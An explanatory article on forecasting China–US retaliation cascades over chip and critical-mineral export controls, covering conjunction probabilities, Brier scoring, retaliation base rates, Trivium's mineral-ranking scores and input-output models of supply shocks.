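# Forecasting retaliation and supply-chain spillovers from technology sanctions

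## What is a retaliation cascade, and what must a forecast of one get right?

A retaliation cascade is a chain of events that begins when one government restricts trade in a technology or takes control of a foreign-owned firm. The target responds with a countermeasure, a restriction of its own. The countermeasure's effects spread through supply chains to companies and countries that neither side was targeting, and any of the governments involved may add further measures. The most prominent recent cases are between the United States, which limits China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China, which limits exports of minerals that foreign factories struggle to buy elsewhere. A government considering a restriction would like to know beforehand how the target will respond and who will bear the cost, and a carmaker would like to know how much metal to stock.

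### The measures

An export control is a government rule that bans certain exports or requires a licence for them. A licence is official permission for a specific transaction, and only a small share of US exports need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*. Many controls cover dual-use items, which EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* defines as goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

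In December 2024, China announced that exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials were "not to be permitted in principle", and that graphite exporters would face stricter licensing checks on the buyer and the intended use. China has suspended that clause of the announcement until 27 January 2027, according to the Xinhua report *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension is part of the trade truce of late 2025, in which the United States and China paused several tariffs and export controls.

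A measure's legal form is an imperfect guide to how much trade it stops. A licensing rule works like a ban if officials refuse nearly every application, and some trade continues under bans. Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues note in *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank study, that rare earths kept flowing from China to targeted countries even under purported bans, partly through smuggling and partly because the "bans" were really licensing rules.

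Some controls name buyers instead of goods. The US version is the Entity List, on which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, puts foreign organisations that it believes act, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to supply them, and officials generally apply a presumption of denial. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiary unless it was also on the list. *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) announced the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. That rule is suspended under the truce through 10 January 2027, according to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026).

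China has comparable lists. In April 2025 it put 16 US entities on an export control list that bars them from receiving dual-use items, and 11 on an "unreliable entity list" that bars them from trading with China or making new investments there. It has suspended measures under both lists for two months from 10 November 2026, but this does not restore free trade. Exporters to the 16 must still apply for licences, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a similar approval process for Chinese companies that want to deal with firms on the other list.

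Seizures of firms also vary in degree. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a guide from the UN's trade and development body, distinguishes direct expropriation, in which the state transfers the title or physically takes the property, from indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses any meaningful ability to manage, use or control the business. The word "seizure" only loosely describes what happened in 2025 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. The minister gained power to block or reverse company decisions. A court suspended the chief executive and moved nearly all the shares to a trustee, in proceedings that the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls completely separate.

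### First-order and second-order effects

Suppose Country A stops selling chip-making machines to Country B, and B's chipmakers lose output. That loss is a first-order effect, meaning the effect of a restriction on the party it targets. B responds by requiring licences for a metal it refines, and issues them slowly. A factory in Country C puts three dollars' worth of the metal into a small motor, and a carmaker in Country D puts the motor into a $30,000 car. When the metal runs short, the factory stops, and soon the carmaker cannot finish its cars. The losses in C and D are second-order effects, meaning harm that comes from the response to a restriction or spreads to parties the restriction did not target. If A's own factories also need the metal, their losses are second-order effects of A's original decision too.

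In this example, a $30,000 product depends on $3 of metal. The real disparity is smaller but still large. Aguilar and colleagues put the world market for rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and lenses, at around $5 billion a year. The industries that rely on them account for 4 to 7% of US output.

Mineral controls can also harm a country indirectly, by cutting off its foreign suppliers. *Security Holism* (Combs 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission by an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, separates three ways Chinese mineral controls can hurt the United States. American factories may fail to get a material. Foreign suppliers may fail to get it, so that Americans cannot buy, say, Japanese magnets. Or everyone may still get it, but at a much higher price. Combs argues that the United States had seen few major disruptions from the controls because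 it makes so few of the goods that use these minerals and imports the finished goods instead. A forecaster who looked only at US mineral imports would therefore miss much of the country's exposure.

### Six questions

A forecast of a cascade has to answer six questions:

1. Will the target retaliate, and by when?
2. Which measure will it choose?
3. How much supply will buyers lose after licences, stocks and rerouting?
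4. How far will the loss spread through other industries and countries?
5. How long will it last?
6. Will it draw a further measure?

A forecast that a country will retaliate is weak unless it specifies the measure. Combs lists matching tariffs, company blacklists, investigations of foreign industries and mineral controls among China's usual tools, and these differ greatly in the damage they do. Controls on a metal that only China refines can stop factories, while Combs judges that sanctions on US defence contractors have little impact on either country.

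The size of the announced cut is a poor guide to the shortage. Suppose a factory uses 100 tonnes of a metal a month, and a control reduces direct shipments by 70 tonnes. Rerouting, or trade through a third country, replaces 30 of those tonnes. The factory is now 40 tonnes short each month, but if it has 120 tonnes in store, it can keep running as normal for three months. Aguilar and colleagues report a similar gap in real trade data. In April and May 2025, Chinese customs data showed exports of the main restricted rare earth products to the United States down 69% on the 2024 average, while US import data showed a fall of 37%. Shipping delays and rerouting could each explain part of the difference. When China restricted gallium and germanium, rerouting did much to keep US consumption steady.

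The duration of an export control matters as much as its depth because buyers hold stocks. Press reports cited in the same study put Western rare earth inventories at two to three months of use, or three to six at most. New mines, refineries and recycling plants would weaken China's hold on supply after roughly two to five years. A control that ends before stocks run out will cause scattered disruption. The restrictions of April 2025 disrupted supply for about two months, during which Ford shut a factory and Suzuki halted production of one model, but supply pressures across industry as a whole stayed contained. If a control lasts for years, customers learn to do without the supplier. The damage is worst in between, after stocks run out and before new supply arrives, so a forecast with the right depth but the wrong duration can miss it completely.

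Aguilar and colleagues consider that the United States might respond to a rare earth cut-off with further measures, such as tighter chip controls, and that other large economies might retaliate if China restricted sales to them too. For each such step, the forecaster has to work through the list again with the new target.

### Why the full story is less likely than it sounds

Here is a plausible story in five steps. The target retaliates; it does so with a mineral control; supply falls below what factories need; car plants abroad stop; and they stay shut for at least three months. Give each step a 70% chance, assuming that all the steps before it have happened. Most people would call every one of those steps likely. The chance of all five is

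0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168,

or about 17%. For the whole story to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of about 87%.

The calculation requires each probability to take the earlier steps as given, but the steps do not have to be independent. A government angry enough to retaliate may well be angry enough to pick a harsh measure, in which case the probability of a harsh measure should be higher than it would be for a government chosen at random.

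Even professional forecasters can judge a chain of events to be more likely than one of its links. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and typically answered 0.14%. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and typically answered 0.47%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has occurred, and that this higher number then pulls up their estimate for the pair. An analyst estimating the chance of a rare earth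 ban that shuts car plants could easily make the same mistake, by judging how likely the plants are to close *if* the ban comes.

The remedy is to set out the alternatives as a tree, with a branch wherever the story could end early. With the same 70% at each step, the tree looks like this:

| Where the story ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| The target does not retaliate | 30.0% |
| It retaliates, but not with a mineral control | 21.0% |
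| It controls the mineral, but enough still gets through | 14.7% |
| Supply falls short, but car plants keep running | 10.3% |
| Car plants stop, but for less than three months | 7.2% |
| Car plants stop for three months or more | 16.8% |

The tree also helps correct the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate an outcome that can happen in several ways. Car plants stop in the last two rows, which together have a 24% chance. But they might also stop in the second row, if the target withheld a finished component instead of a mineral. If a third of the cases in that row end this way, the total chance of a stoppage rises by 7 points to 31%. Someone who thinks only about the vivid story is likely to overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of a stoppage. Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a run of likely steps seem more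 probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

### Base rates and scores

The 70% figures above are invented. A real forecast usually starts with a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the top accuracy score in a tournament described in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, starts there and then breaks the problem into parts. But analysts can reasonably disagree about which past cases are comparable. Suppose a government has retaliated against six of the eight major technology controls imposed on it, but only ten of fifty foreign restrictions of every size. Its base rate of retaliation is 75% if analysts compare the next restriction with the major technology controls, and 20% if they compare it with all foreign restrictions.

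The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For comparison, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in past tournaments, averaged 0.086 on a mixed set of questions, adjusted for difficulty.

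Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 80% and says so can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% or hedging down to 60% raises the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten rain forecasts for ten occasions, on three of which it rained. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could do no better than say 30% each time, for a score of 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier's original figures are double these because he added the scores for "rain" and "no rain".) Predictions of retaliation should face the same comparison. If a government retaliates nine times out of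 ten, an analyst who always says 90% will average 0.09 and appear to score very well without knowing anything about the case at hand. A single result proves little either way, because events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, which estimate what will follow if a stated event happens. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that if Washington restricts certain machines, Beijing will restrict a certain metal within 60 days. If Washington never restricts the machines, the forecast can't be scored and is left out of the forecaster's record.

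Asking for the chance that both events happen does little to solve this problem, although that question always has an answer. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of the US restriction at 25%, but one thinks Chinese retaliation would then be 80% likely and the other 20%. Their forecasts for both events happening are 20% and 5%. If the restriction never comes, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.0025, so the second analyst looks better even though nothing has tested the disagreement about retaliation.

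The forecasts that get tested may also be unrepresentative. Governments tend to hold back where they expect the harshest retaliation, so predictions of severe retaliation may be the least likely to be tested. For example, Combs thought in 2025 that allies would resist new US-led controls on chip equipment far more than they had in 2023, because Chinese retaliation could now hurt them more.

Economic models have the same problem. Aguilar and colleagues estimate that US output would fall by 0.3 to 0.6% if stringent but partial Chinese restrictions on rare earths lasted 18 months. The squeeze of spring 2025 lasted about two months, so the lack of a visible drop in US output that year is not evidence for or against their estimate. Parts of such a forecast can still be tested, such as how far exports fall in the first weeks or how fast prices climb. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently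 Asked Questions* (2024) describes a similar practice, in which staff break a policymaker's broad question into narrow ones that will have a definite answer, and score those.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A useful warning can also score badly as a forecast because people act on it. If an analyst gives an 80% chance that a metal control will close car plants within three months, carmakers may stockpile the metal and keep the plants open when the control arrives. The forecast then scores 0.64, though it may have been the most useful advice the industry got that year. Combs reports similar preparation after the first Chinese mineral controls of 2023, when companies correctly anticipated specific later targets and some large producers built up stocks. When China restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, Japan's existing inventories and varied suppliers reduced the damage.

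The argument is open to abuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster failed to arrive can say that the warning averted it. The remedy should come after the warning and be large enough to account for the lack of damage; a month of extra stock does not explain why a six-month cut-off did no harm. Other factors may also have kept supply going. Aguilar and colleagues attribute the mild effects of past Chinese restrictions partly to Japan's 2010 emergency programme to find new suppliers and build stocks, and partly to China's own reluctance to drive customers towards substitutes. A forecaster who had predicted severe damage in 2010 could fairly point to the emergency programme, but should have allowed for China's reluctance, which already existed when the forecast was made.

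## Can analysts predict when China will retaliate and which goods it will restrict?

Between July 2023 and June 2026, China announced ten rounds of export controls that analysts have read as retaliation or a warning. The table pairs each round with the foreign action that came before it. Most of the dates up to October 2025 are from Wachtmeister's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), a Swedish study of the controls and their market effects.

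| Foreign action | Chinese measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls (7 October 2022), then Japanese and Dutch ones (March to June 2023) | Licences for gallium and germanium (3 July 2023) | 9 months after the US rules, 3 days after the final Dutch ones |
| Tighter US chip controls (17 October 2023) | Licences for graphite (20 October 2023) | 3 days |
| No single trigger | Ban on exporting technology for making rare earth magnets (21 December 2023) | – |
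| No single trigger | Licences for antimony (15 August 2024) | – |
| Third round of US chip controls (2 December 2024) | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US (3 December 2024) | 1 day |
| 10% US tariff (4 February 2025) | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium (4 February 2025) | Same day |
| Further 34% US tariff (2 April 2025) | Licences for seven rare earths (4 April 2025) | 2 days |
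| US affiliates rule (29 September 2025) | Five more rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods (9 October 2025) | 10 days |
| Japanese leader's remarks on Taiwan (autumn 2025) | Ban on dual-use exports for Japanese military use (6 January 2026) | About 2 months |
| Pentagon lists 65 more Chinese firms (8 June 2026) | Ban on dual-use exports to ten US firms (22 June 2026) | 14 days |

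The time China took to retaliate shrank from months to days as it built up its legal tools. Combs attributes the early delays to an unfinished control system, and thinks officials had prepared the later measures in advance and were waiting for a trigger. Medeiros and Polk (2025) give a similar account. After the 2018 trade war, Chinese officials decided that their older means of coercion were inadequate, wrote new laws that often copied American ones, and tested them occasionally before using them in earnest.

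Not every round of Chinese export controls fits the pattern of retaliation for a foreign action. Trivium China's *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals* treated the magnet technology ban as a response to foreign chip controls and trade investigations, but Combs, also of Trivium, later described it as protection for Chinese industry. Combs reads the antimony controls as a warning issued as tensions rose.

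China usually justifies its export controls on general security grounds, but MOFCOM (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry, openly blamed its measures against Japan on the Japanese leader's remarks about possible armed intervention in the Taiwan Strait. A forecaster who watched only for new trade restrictions as a trigger would have missed the case. So would one who asked only which mineral China would restrict next, because the ban depended on who would use the goods and how. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), it covered Japanese military buyers, military uses and anything else that might strengthen Japan's military.

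### How often does China answer?

In *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, Luck and Gray find strong evidence in four case studies that China's controls developed mainly in response to American ones, often within days. But cases of retaliation alone can't show how often China retaliates. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to start with foreign measures and include those China didn't retaliate against.

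Nine US steps stand out between October 2022 and October 2025. They are the three rounds of chip controls in the table, four tariff increases (February, March, 2 April and 9–10 April 2025), a ban on exports of chip design software in May 2025, and the affiliates rule. China responded to five of the nine with a new mineral control within a month, a base rate of 56%. All five responses came within ten days.

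Of the other four US measures, the chip controls of October 2022 drew no mineral control for nine months. China answered the March 2025 tariff mainly with tariffs on US farm goods, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy, called perhaps the toughest part of a largely restrained package. It matched the increases of 9–10 April with its own tariffs, then announced that it would not respond to further increases. Wachtmeister records no new control after the software ban, but China may not have needed one because its rare earth licensing was already in place. Within five weeks, China had agreed to speed up approvals and the United States had lifted the ban. Counting only announced controls therefore misses retaliation through slow licensing.

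The 56% rate is sensitive to how a few events are classified. If the two April tariff increases count as one exchange, the rate is five in eight, or 63%. If the October 2025 package was China's own initiative rather than a response to the affiliates rule, the rate is four in nine, or 44%. Counting retaliatory tariffs as well as mineral controls raises the original rate to seven in nine, or 78%.

Most smaller US measures, by contrast, drew no mineral control. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 154 Chinese companies added to the Entity List in 2023 and 264 in 2024. China announced five rounds of controls in those two years, or about one for every 84 companies. The United States lists companies in batches, so it made far fewer than 418 separate decisions, but most of those decisions still drew no mineral control. *Appendix 1. US Restrictions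 Timeline* (2025) records additions to the list in April, July and November 2021, well before China first used mineral controls in this dispute.

According to the research firm Kharon, every update to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies from 2021 until June 2026 drew protests from Beijing or denials from the companies, but no formal trade measures. The June 2026 update added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, and China retaliated within two weeks. An analyst relying on the list's history would have put the chance of retaliation close to zero.

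That failure reflects the wider problem that China's behaviour has changed over the period the data cover. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) judges China's retaliation in the first half of 2025 more forceful than in the trade war of 2018–2020. US behaviour has changed too. Kharon reports that by mid-2026 the United States had gone eight months without adding anyone to the Entity List, the longest gap since 2008, so the truce was also leaving analysts without new cases to study.

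After a large US technology control or tariff aimed at China, a forecaster could reasonably start with about a 50% chance that China will impose a new mineral control within a month, and a chance well above 50% that it will take some countermeasure. For a routine company listing, the starting estimate should be much lower, but above zero given the events of June 2026.

### Trivium China's point system

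Trivium made the most explicit attempt to predict which goods China will restrict. Its ranking uses production figures from January 2024, and Trivium last revised the point totals on 14 March that year.

Trivium scored 73 minerals on five criteria. Each mineral appears on at least one official list of critical minerals in the United States, the European Union, Japan or China. Trivium tried to judge which minerals to restrict as Beijing would, rather than by how exposed Western buyers were.

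| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Official critical mineral lists | US +5, EU +5, Japan +3 |
| Key input for foreign industry | Chips +5, batteries +5, dual-use technology +5, other high technology +3 |
| China's share of world extraction and of world processing (scored separately) | Over 75%: +5; over 50%: +3; over 25%: +1 |
| Share of its raw material that China imports | Over 75%: −5; over 50%: −3; over 25%: −1 |
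| Share of its output that China exports | Over 75%: −5; over 50%: −3; over 25%: −1 |

Tungsten came top with 33 points. Trivium published the total without a breakdown, but the rules leave few ways to reach it. Tungsten is on all three foreign lists, which gives 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. China accounts for 81% of world production, and if it holds a similar share of processing, that adds 5 + 5 = 10. It exports only about 19% of its output and depends little on imports, so it loses nothing. The remaining 10 points would come from two of the five-point industrial uses:

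13 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 33.

Copper's 27 points are harder to reconstruct. It is on the EU list (5 points), Trivium considered it critical to every industry in the study (18), and China has about a third of world smelting capacity (1). These add up to 24 before any deduction for imported ore. Trivium may also have given points for a separate US Department of Energy list that includes copper.

As a check, Trivium applied the system to minerals that China had already restricted. Graphite, germanium and gallium ranked second, fourth and fifth. This is weak evidence, because Trivium designed the system after those controls and was very unlikely to choose criteria that contradicted them. A better test is whether China later restricted the nine minerals that Trivium then named as most at risk.

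| Mineral | Trivium's points | China's share of world production | New control after the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 33 | 81% | February 2025 |
| Rare earths | 30 | 68% | April 2025 |
| Vanadium | 30 | 68% | None |
| Magnesium | 28 | 88% | None |
| Copper | 27 | About 33% | None |
| Indium | 25 | 66% | February 2025 |
| Titanium | 25 | 36% | None |
| Antimony | 24 | 48% | August 2024 |
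| Bismuth | 24 | 80% | February 2025 |

Trivium scored five hits and four false alarms. It also left two minerals off the list, tellurium and molybdenum, which China restricted in February 2025. So it caught five of the seven minerals that came under new controls. (The superhard materials in the December 2024 ban, mainly synthetic diamond and the equipment for making it, would be a third omission for anyone who counts them as minerals.)

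This is much better than chance. With the three already restricted minerals removed and rare earths counted as one, 70 candidates remained, and China went on to restrict seven of them. Nine names picked at random would include 0.9 of those seven on average, and five or more about once in 5,000 tries. But random picking is a weak baseline, because anyone following the subject would have looked first at minerals that China dominates.

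A tougher test is whether Trivium's points predict restrictions better than China's production share alone. The table has five minerals that China went on to restrict and four that it didn't, which makes 20 pairs of one restricted and one unrestricted mineral. A useful ranking should usually put the restricted mineral higher. Counting ties as half, Trivium's points order 8 pairs correctly, slightly worse than the 10 expected by chance, while production share orders 12.5 correctly. Three of the five restricted minerals were in the bottom four places of Trivium's ranking.

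The comparison can't show that production share is the better guide, because it covers only nine minerals, all of which Trivium had already picked out. A ranking by share across all 73 would probably have flagged tellurium, since Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) puts China's share of tellurium production at around 80%. But it would also have produced false alarms, including magnesium. Wachtmeister notes that China is among the top three producers at 29 of the refining stages in a British survey of 82 materials, so a large production share alone leaves many candidates. Trivium's system seems to have produced a good shortlist but ranked the minerals on it poorly.

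The weights may explain why, since a mineral could gain up to 41 points for its importance abroad and China's hold on supply but lose at most 10 for the cost to China. Trivium's notes contained good reasons to doubt all four false alarms, but each reason took few or no points off a mineral's score. China exports more than half its magnesium and, by Trivium's estimate, more than half its titanium in some form, so controls would hurt Chinese producers. Other countries could produce more vanadium if they paid for it. Chinese copper smelters rely on foreign ore.

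A forecast can name the right mineral but miss which products China will restrict. Trivium emphasised indium's role in electronic displays, but the controls, which Combs lists item by item, cover indium phosphide and two other indium compounds, not the metal itself. A display manufacturer that stockpiled indium metal because of Trivium's ranking would have prepared for a restriction that China did not impose. Similarly, the molybdenum control covers only a fine powder for missile parts.

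Trivium also gave no dates or probabilities, so its list cannot be given a Brier score, and a good counted as a false alarm would become a hit if China restricted it later. Trivium said controls on tungsten, its top candidate, did not look imminent, and China imposed them about eleven months later.

### What analysts expected in early 2025

Carnegie published its forecast on 14 February 2025, ten days after the controls on five metals. It considered Chinese countermeasures guaranteed if the United States escalated both its tariffs and its chip controls. It thought graphite was the logical next candidate for an outright ban, and named rare earths and titanium as other possibilities. China imposed controls on rare earths seven weeks later. It included graphite anode materials in its October 2025 package but suspended those controls a day before they were due to start, and it has not included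 titanium in any round.

Combs testified on 24 April 2025, after the first rare earth controls, and focused more on how China would behave than on particular minerals. Combs expected China to keep using export controls as long as foreign trade actions threatened it, to mirror those actions where it could, and to impose more damaging controls when the foreign actions did more harm. Combs also expected China to retaliate forcefully but not act first, and to extend its controls gradually from minerals to other industrial inputs.

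Most of these predictions held up. The October package extended to battery materials and equipment. In June 2026 China responded to a list of companies with its own lists, which barred the ten firms from obtaining dual-use goods and 46 firms from selling to the Chinese government. The claim that China would not strike first is harder to judge because it depends mostly on how one interprets the events of October 2025.

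### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry published six announcements. They added five rare earths to the seven that already required export licences and imposed controls on lithium batteries, cathode and graphite anode materials, and the equipment and technology for making them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the controls on rare earth mining technology took effect immediately and the battery controls were to start on 8 November.

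In the most ambitious announcement, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), MOFCOM claimed authority over goods that foreign companies made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign exporter would need a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets, certain metal targets used to coat chips, or parts containing the magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. If a German firm sold a $200 motor module to a factory in Mexico, 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnet would be enough to require a licence. The rule also covered listed items that foreign companies made from Chinese rare earths with Chinese processing technology.

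The ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign military users. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips (logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers) and for AI research with potential military uses. Each seller had to give the next buyer a declaration of how much controlled Chinese material the product contained.

Much of this copied American practice. In *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025), a podcast recorded the next day, the former White House official Chris McGuire compared the 0.1% threshold to the US *de minimis* rule, which requires a US licence for foreign-made goods once their American content passes a set share. The notice also extended its near-automatic refusals to subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company, as the US affiliates rule had done ten days earlier.

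The resemblance supports Combs's expectation that China would mirror its opponent. It also suggests that China was responding to the affiliates rule, which is where the Chinese trade scholar Cui begins the account in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Wachtmeister puts more weight on the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for three weeks later, and notes that observers widely saw the package as a significant Chinese escalation. Both accounts can be true, since China may have prepared the rules as a bargaining tool and used the affiliates rule as the occasion to issue them. But an analyst who took "China will not strike first" to mean that China would roughly match the size of each provocation would have been badly surprised.

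Analysts quickly doubted that China could enforce the rules. Carnegie had written in February that the ministry probably lacked the practical ability to enforce rules abroad. McGuire pointed out that chipmakers use only small quantities of rare earths, which China would struggle to trace, and that Taiwan was unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at the chipmaker TSMC. McGuire added that threatening to stop buying TSMC's chips would hurt China more. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, agreed that chipmaking might suffer less than Beijing hoped but expected serious disruption in the rest of manufacturing if China carried out the rules.

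Others warned that the move could backfire on China. Julian Evans-Pritchard and Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics called it "a bit of a gamble" (Ma, 2025, *Here's how Trump can hit China's economy where it really hurts*). The United States could withhold aircraft parts, Windows updates or chip design software. They thought that at best the two countries would return to their uneasy truce, and at worst China would lose much of its access to Western markets and technology.

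McGuire made the most specific forecast. If the United States announced a matching licence requirement for 14-nanometre chips, also starting on 1 December, McGuire predicted that both countries would very likely drop their rules by that date.

On 10 October Trump threatened to impose a 100% tariff and cancel the meeting. The two leaders still met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. The United States reduced tariffs, lifted port fees on Chinese ships and suspended the affiliates rule. China suspended all six announcements on 7 November, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and two days later it suspended the December 2024 ban on mineral sales to the United States.

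Evans-Pritchard and Fahy's best case came true, and China won the suspension of a rule it had strongly opposed, so the gamble had not backfired by the end of the year. They had only called backfiring a risk, without giving a probability, so the outcome doesn't prove them wrong. McGuire correctly predicted that the rules would disappear before 1 December, but the forecast's stated condition was never met, because Washington had threatened tariffs and software restrictions instead of the chip licences.

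The doubts about enforcement remain untested, because the main rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. The bans of June 2026 similarly apply to transfers of Chinese goods between foreign companies, and nobody yet knows whether China will enforce that provision. China has been stricter within its own borders. Kharon reported that Chinese authorities had held two Japanese nationals since May 2026 on suspicion of smuggling rare earths, one of the first known cases of its kind.

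### Would China keep a restriction in place?

Two days before the October announcements, the research institute Resources for the Future published *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths* (2025), which offers a theory of why China might favour only temporary restrictions. It describes a game in which China chooses whether to export or restrict, and the rest of the world chooses whether to wait or invest in its own supply.

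| | The world waits | The world invests |
|---|---|---|
| **China exports** | Trade is stable and the world stays dependent | The world pays for new capacity, and China loses customers if the newcomers can match its prices |
| **China restricts** | Prices rise, and China gains revenue and bargaining power | The world suffers shortages while it builds, and China loses its hold on the market |

When the world waits, China gains only if demand is inelastic, meaning that buyers cut their purchases by proportionally less than the price rises. For example, if China sells 20% less and the price rises by 50%, its revenue is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what it was.

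Resources for the Future concludes that if the game is played once, the only stable outcome is that China exports and the world waits. This holds if the world can see a restriction and respond to it, because China then knows that restricting will lead to investment and prefers to keep exporting. It doesn't hold if both players choose at the same moment, because China would earn more by restricting while the world waits. The conclusion therefore depends on how fast buyers can respond, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

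That delay matters in the repeated version of the game, which is closer to reality. China can restrict exports, collect concessions and relent before foreign projects get far. Prices then fall, investors lose interest and buyers remain dependent on China. The institute thought a restriction lasting several years was relatively unlikely because it would keep prices high enough to fund competitors. But the tactic becomes less effective with each use, because buyers who expect another restriction may invest even after prices fall.

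The theory fit China's harshest measures well. China suspended the October package within a month and the ban on sales to the United States after about eleven months. Both suspensions were still in place in early December 2026, after extensions of two months each. But these outcomes were easier to predict because the theory was published after China had already eased the rare earth squeeze of spring 2025, and that reversal was part of its evidence. The United States also offered concessions and threatened a 100% tariff, and China may have agreed to the truce for those simpler reasons, without worrying much about foreign mines.

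The game describes China's licensing of seven rare earths less well. The licensing was still in force on 1 December 2026, twenty months after it began, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Whether that counts as a lasting restriction depends on how many licences China grants. The game does not include a control that remains in force while officials loosen or tighten it as they like. Such a control may suit China better than either choice in the table, because it maintains the threat without keeping prices permanently high.

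In July 2025 the US Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, a rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years, about $50 above the market price. The repeated game predicts this kind of response from a buyer that fears another cut-off.

The game does not include China's next move. In June 2026 China restricted the investors by putting MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, both heavily backed by the US government, among ten firms barred from receiving Chinese dual-use goods. *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, declared that the pause in the minerals conflict was over. *Dueling lists* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, interpreted the move as measured retaliation within a truce that still held, and pointed out that China's other American customers could keep buying. The extensions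 of November 2026 favour the law firm's interpretation.

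## How do economists estimate how far a supply cut will spread?

After predicting which good a government will restrict, a forecaster estimates how much output other industries will lose. Most estimates start from an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other. The methods differ mainly in how they model an industry that can't buy all the inputs it wants.

### The Leontief model

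The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize for turning these tables into a model. Here is one for an invented economy with two industries and no foreign trade, in millions of dollars:

| Seller | Sales to metal producers | Sales to machinery makers | Sales to final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal producers | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Machinery makers | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 |

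Final buyers are households, governments and investors, and their purchases of $170 million are the economy's GDP. Each dollar of machinery takes 80 ÷ 200 = $0.40 of metal, and each dollar of metal takes 50 ÷ 100 = $0.50 of machinery. Leontief's model treats these ratios as fixed, so that

metal output = 0.4 × machinery output + final sales of metal

machinery output = 0.5 × metal output + final sales of machinery

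Suppose final buyers spend $16 million less on machinery. Machinery makers then order $6.4 million less metal, metal producers order $3.2 million less machinery in turn, and so on. The rounds shrink quickly and add up to a fall of $20 million in machinery output and $8 million in metal output. For hundreds of industries, economists get the same totals in one step from the equation

x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

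where y lists final sales, x lists outputs, A holds the purchases per dollar of output and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The inverse adds up all the rounds.

### Why a supply cut does not fit

In the standard model, supplies are unlimited and only final demand limits output, according to *Comparison to Demand-Driven I-O Models*, a guide from IMPLAN, a company that sells economic modelling software. That assumption fails under an export control, which restricts supply.

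Suppose a foreign control on ore forces metal output down by $10 million. The analyst can't enter this fall into the equation directly, because the equation calculates output from final sales. The analyst has to find a fall in final sales that would reduce metal output by the right amount, and many would. If only final buyers of metal buy less, their purchases and GDP both fall by $8 million. If only final buyers of machinery buy less, their purchases have to fall by $20 million before metal output drops by $10 million. The same shortage reduces GDP by 5% in the first case and 12% in the second, and the analyst can't tell from the table which to choose.

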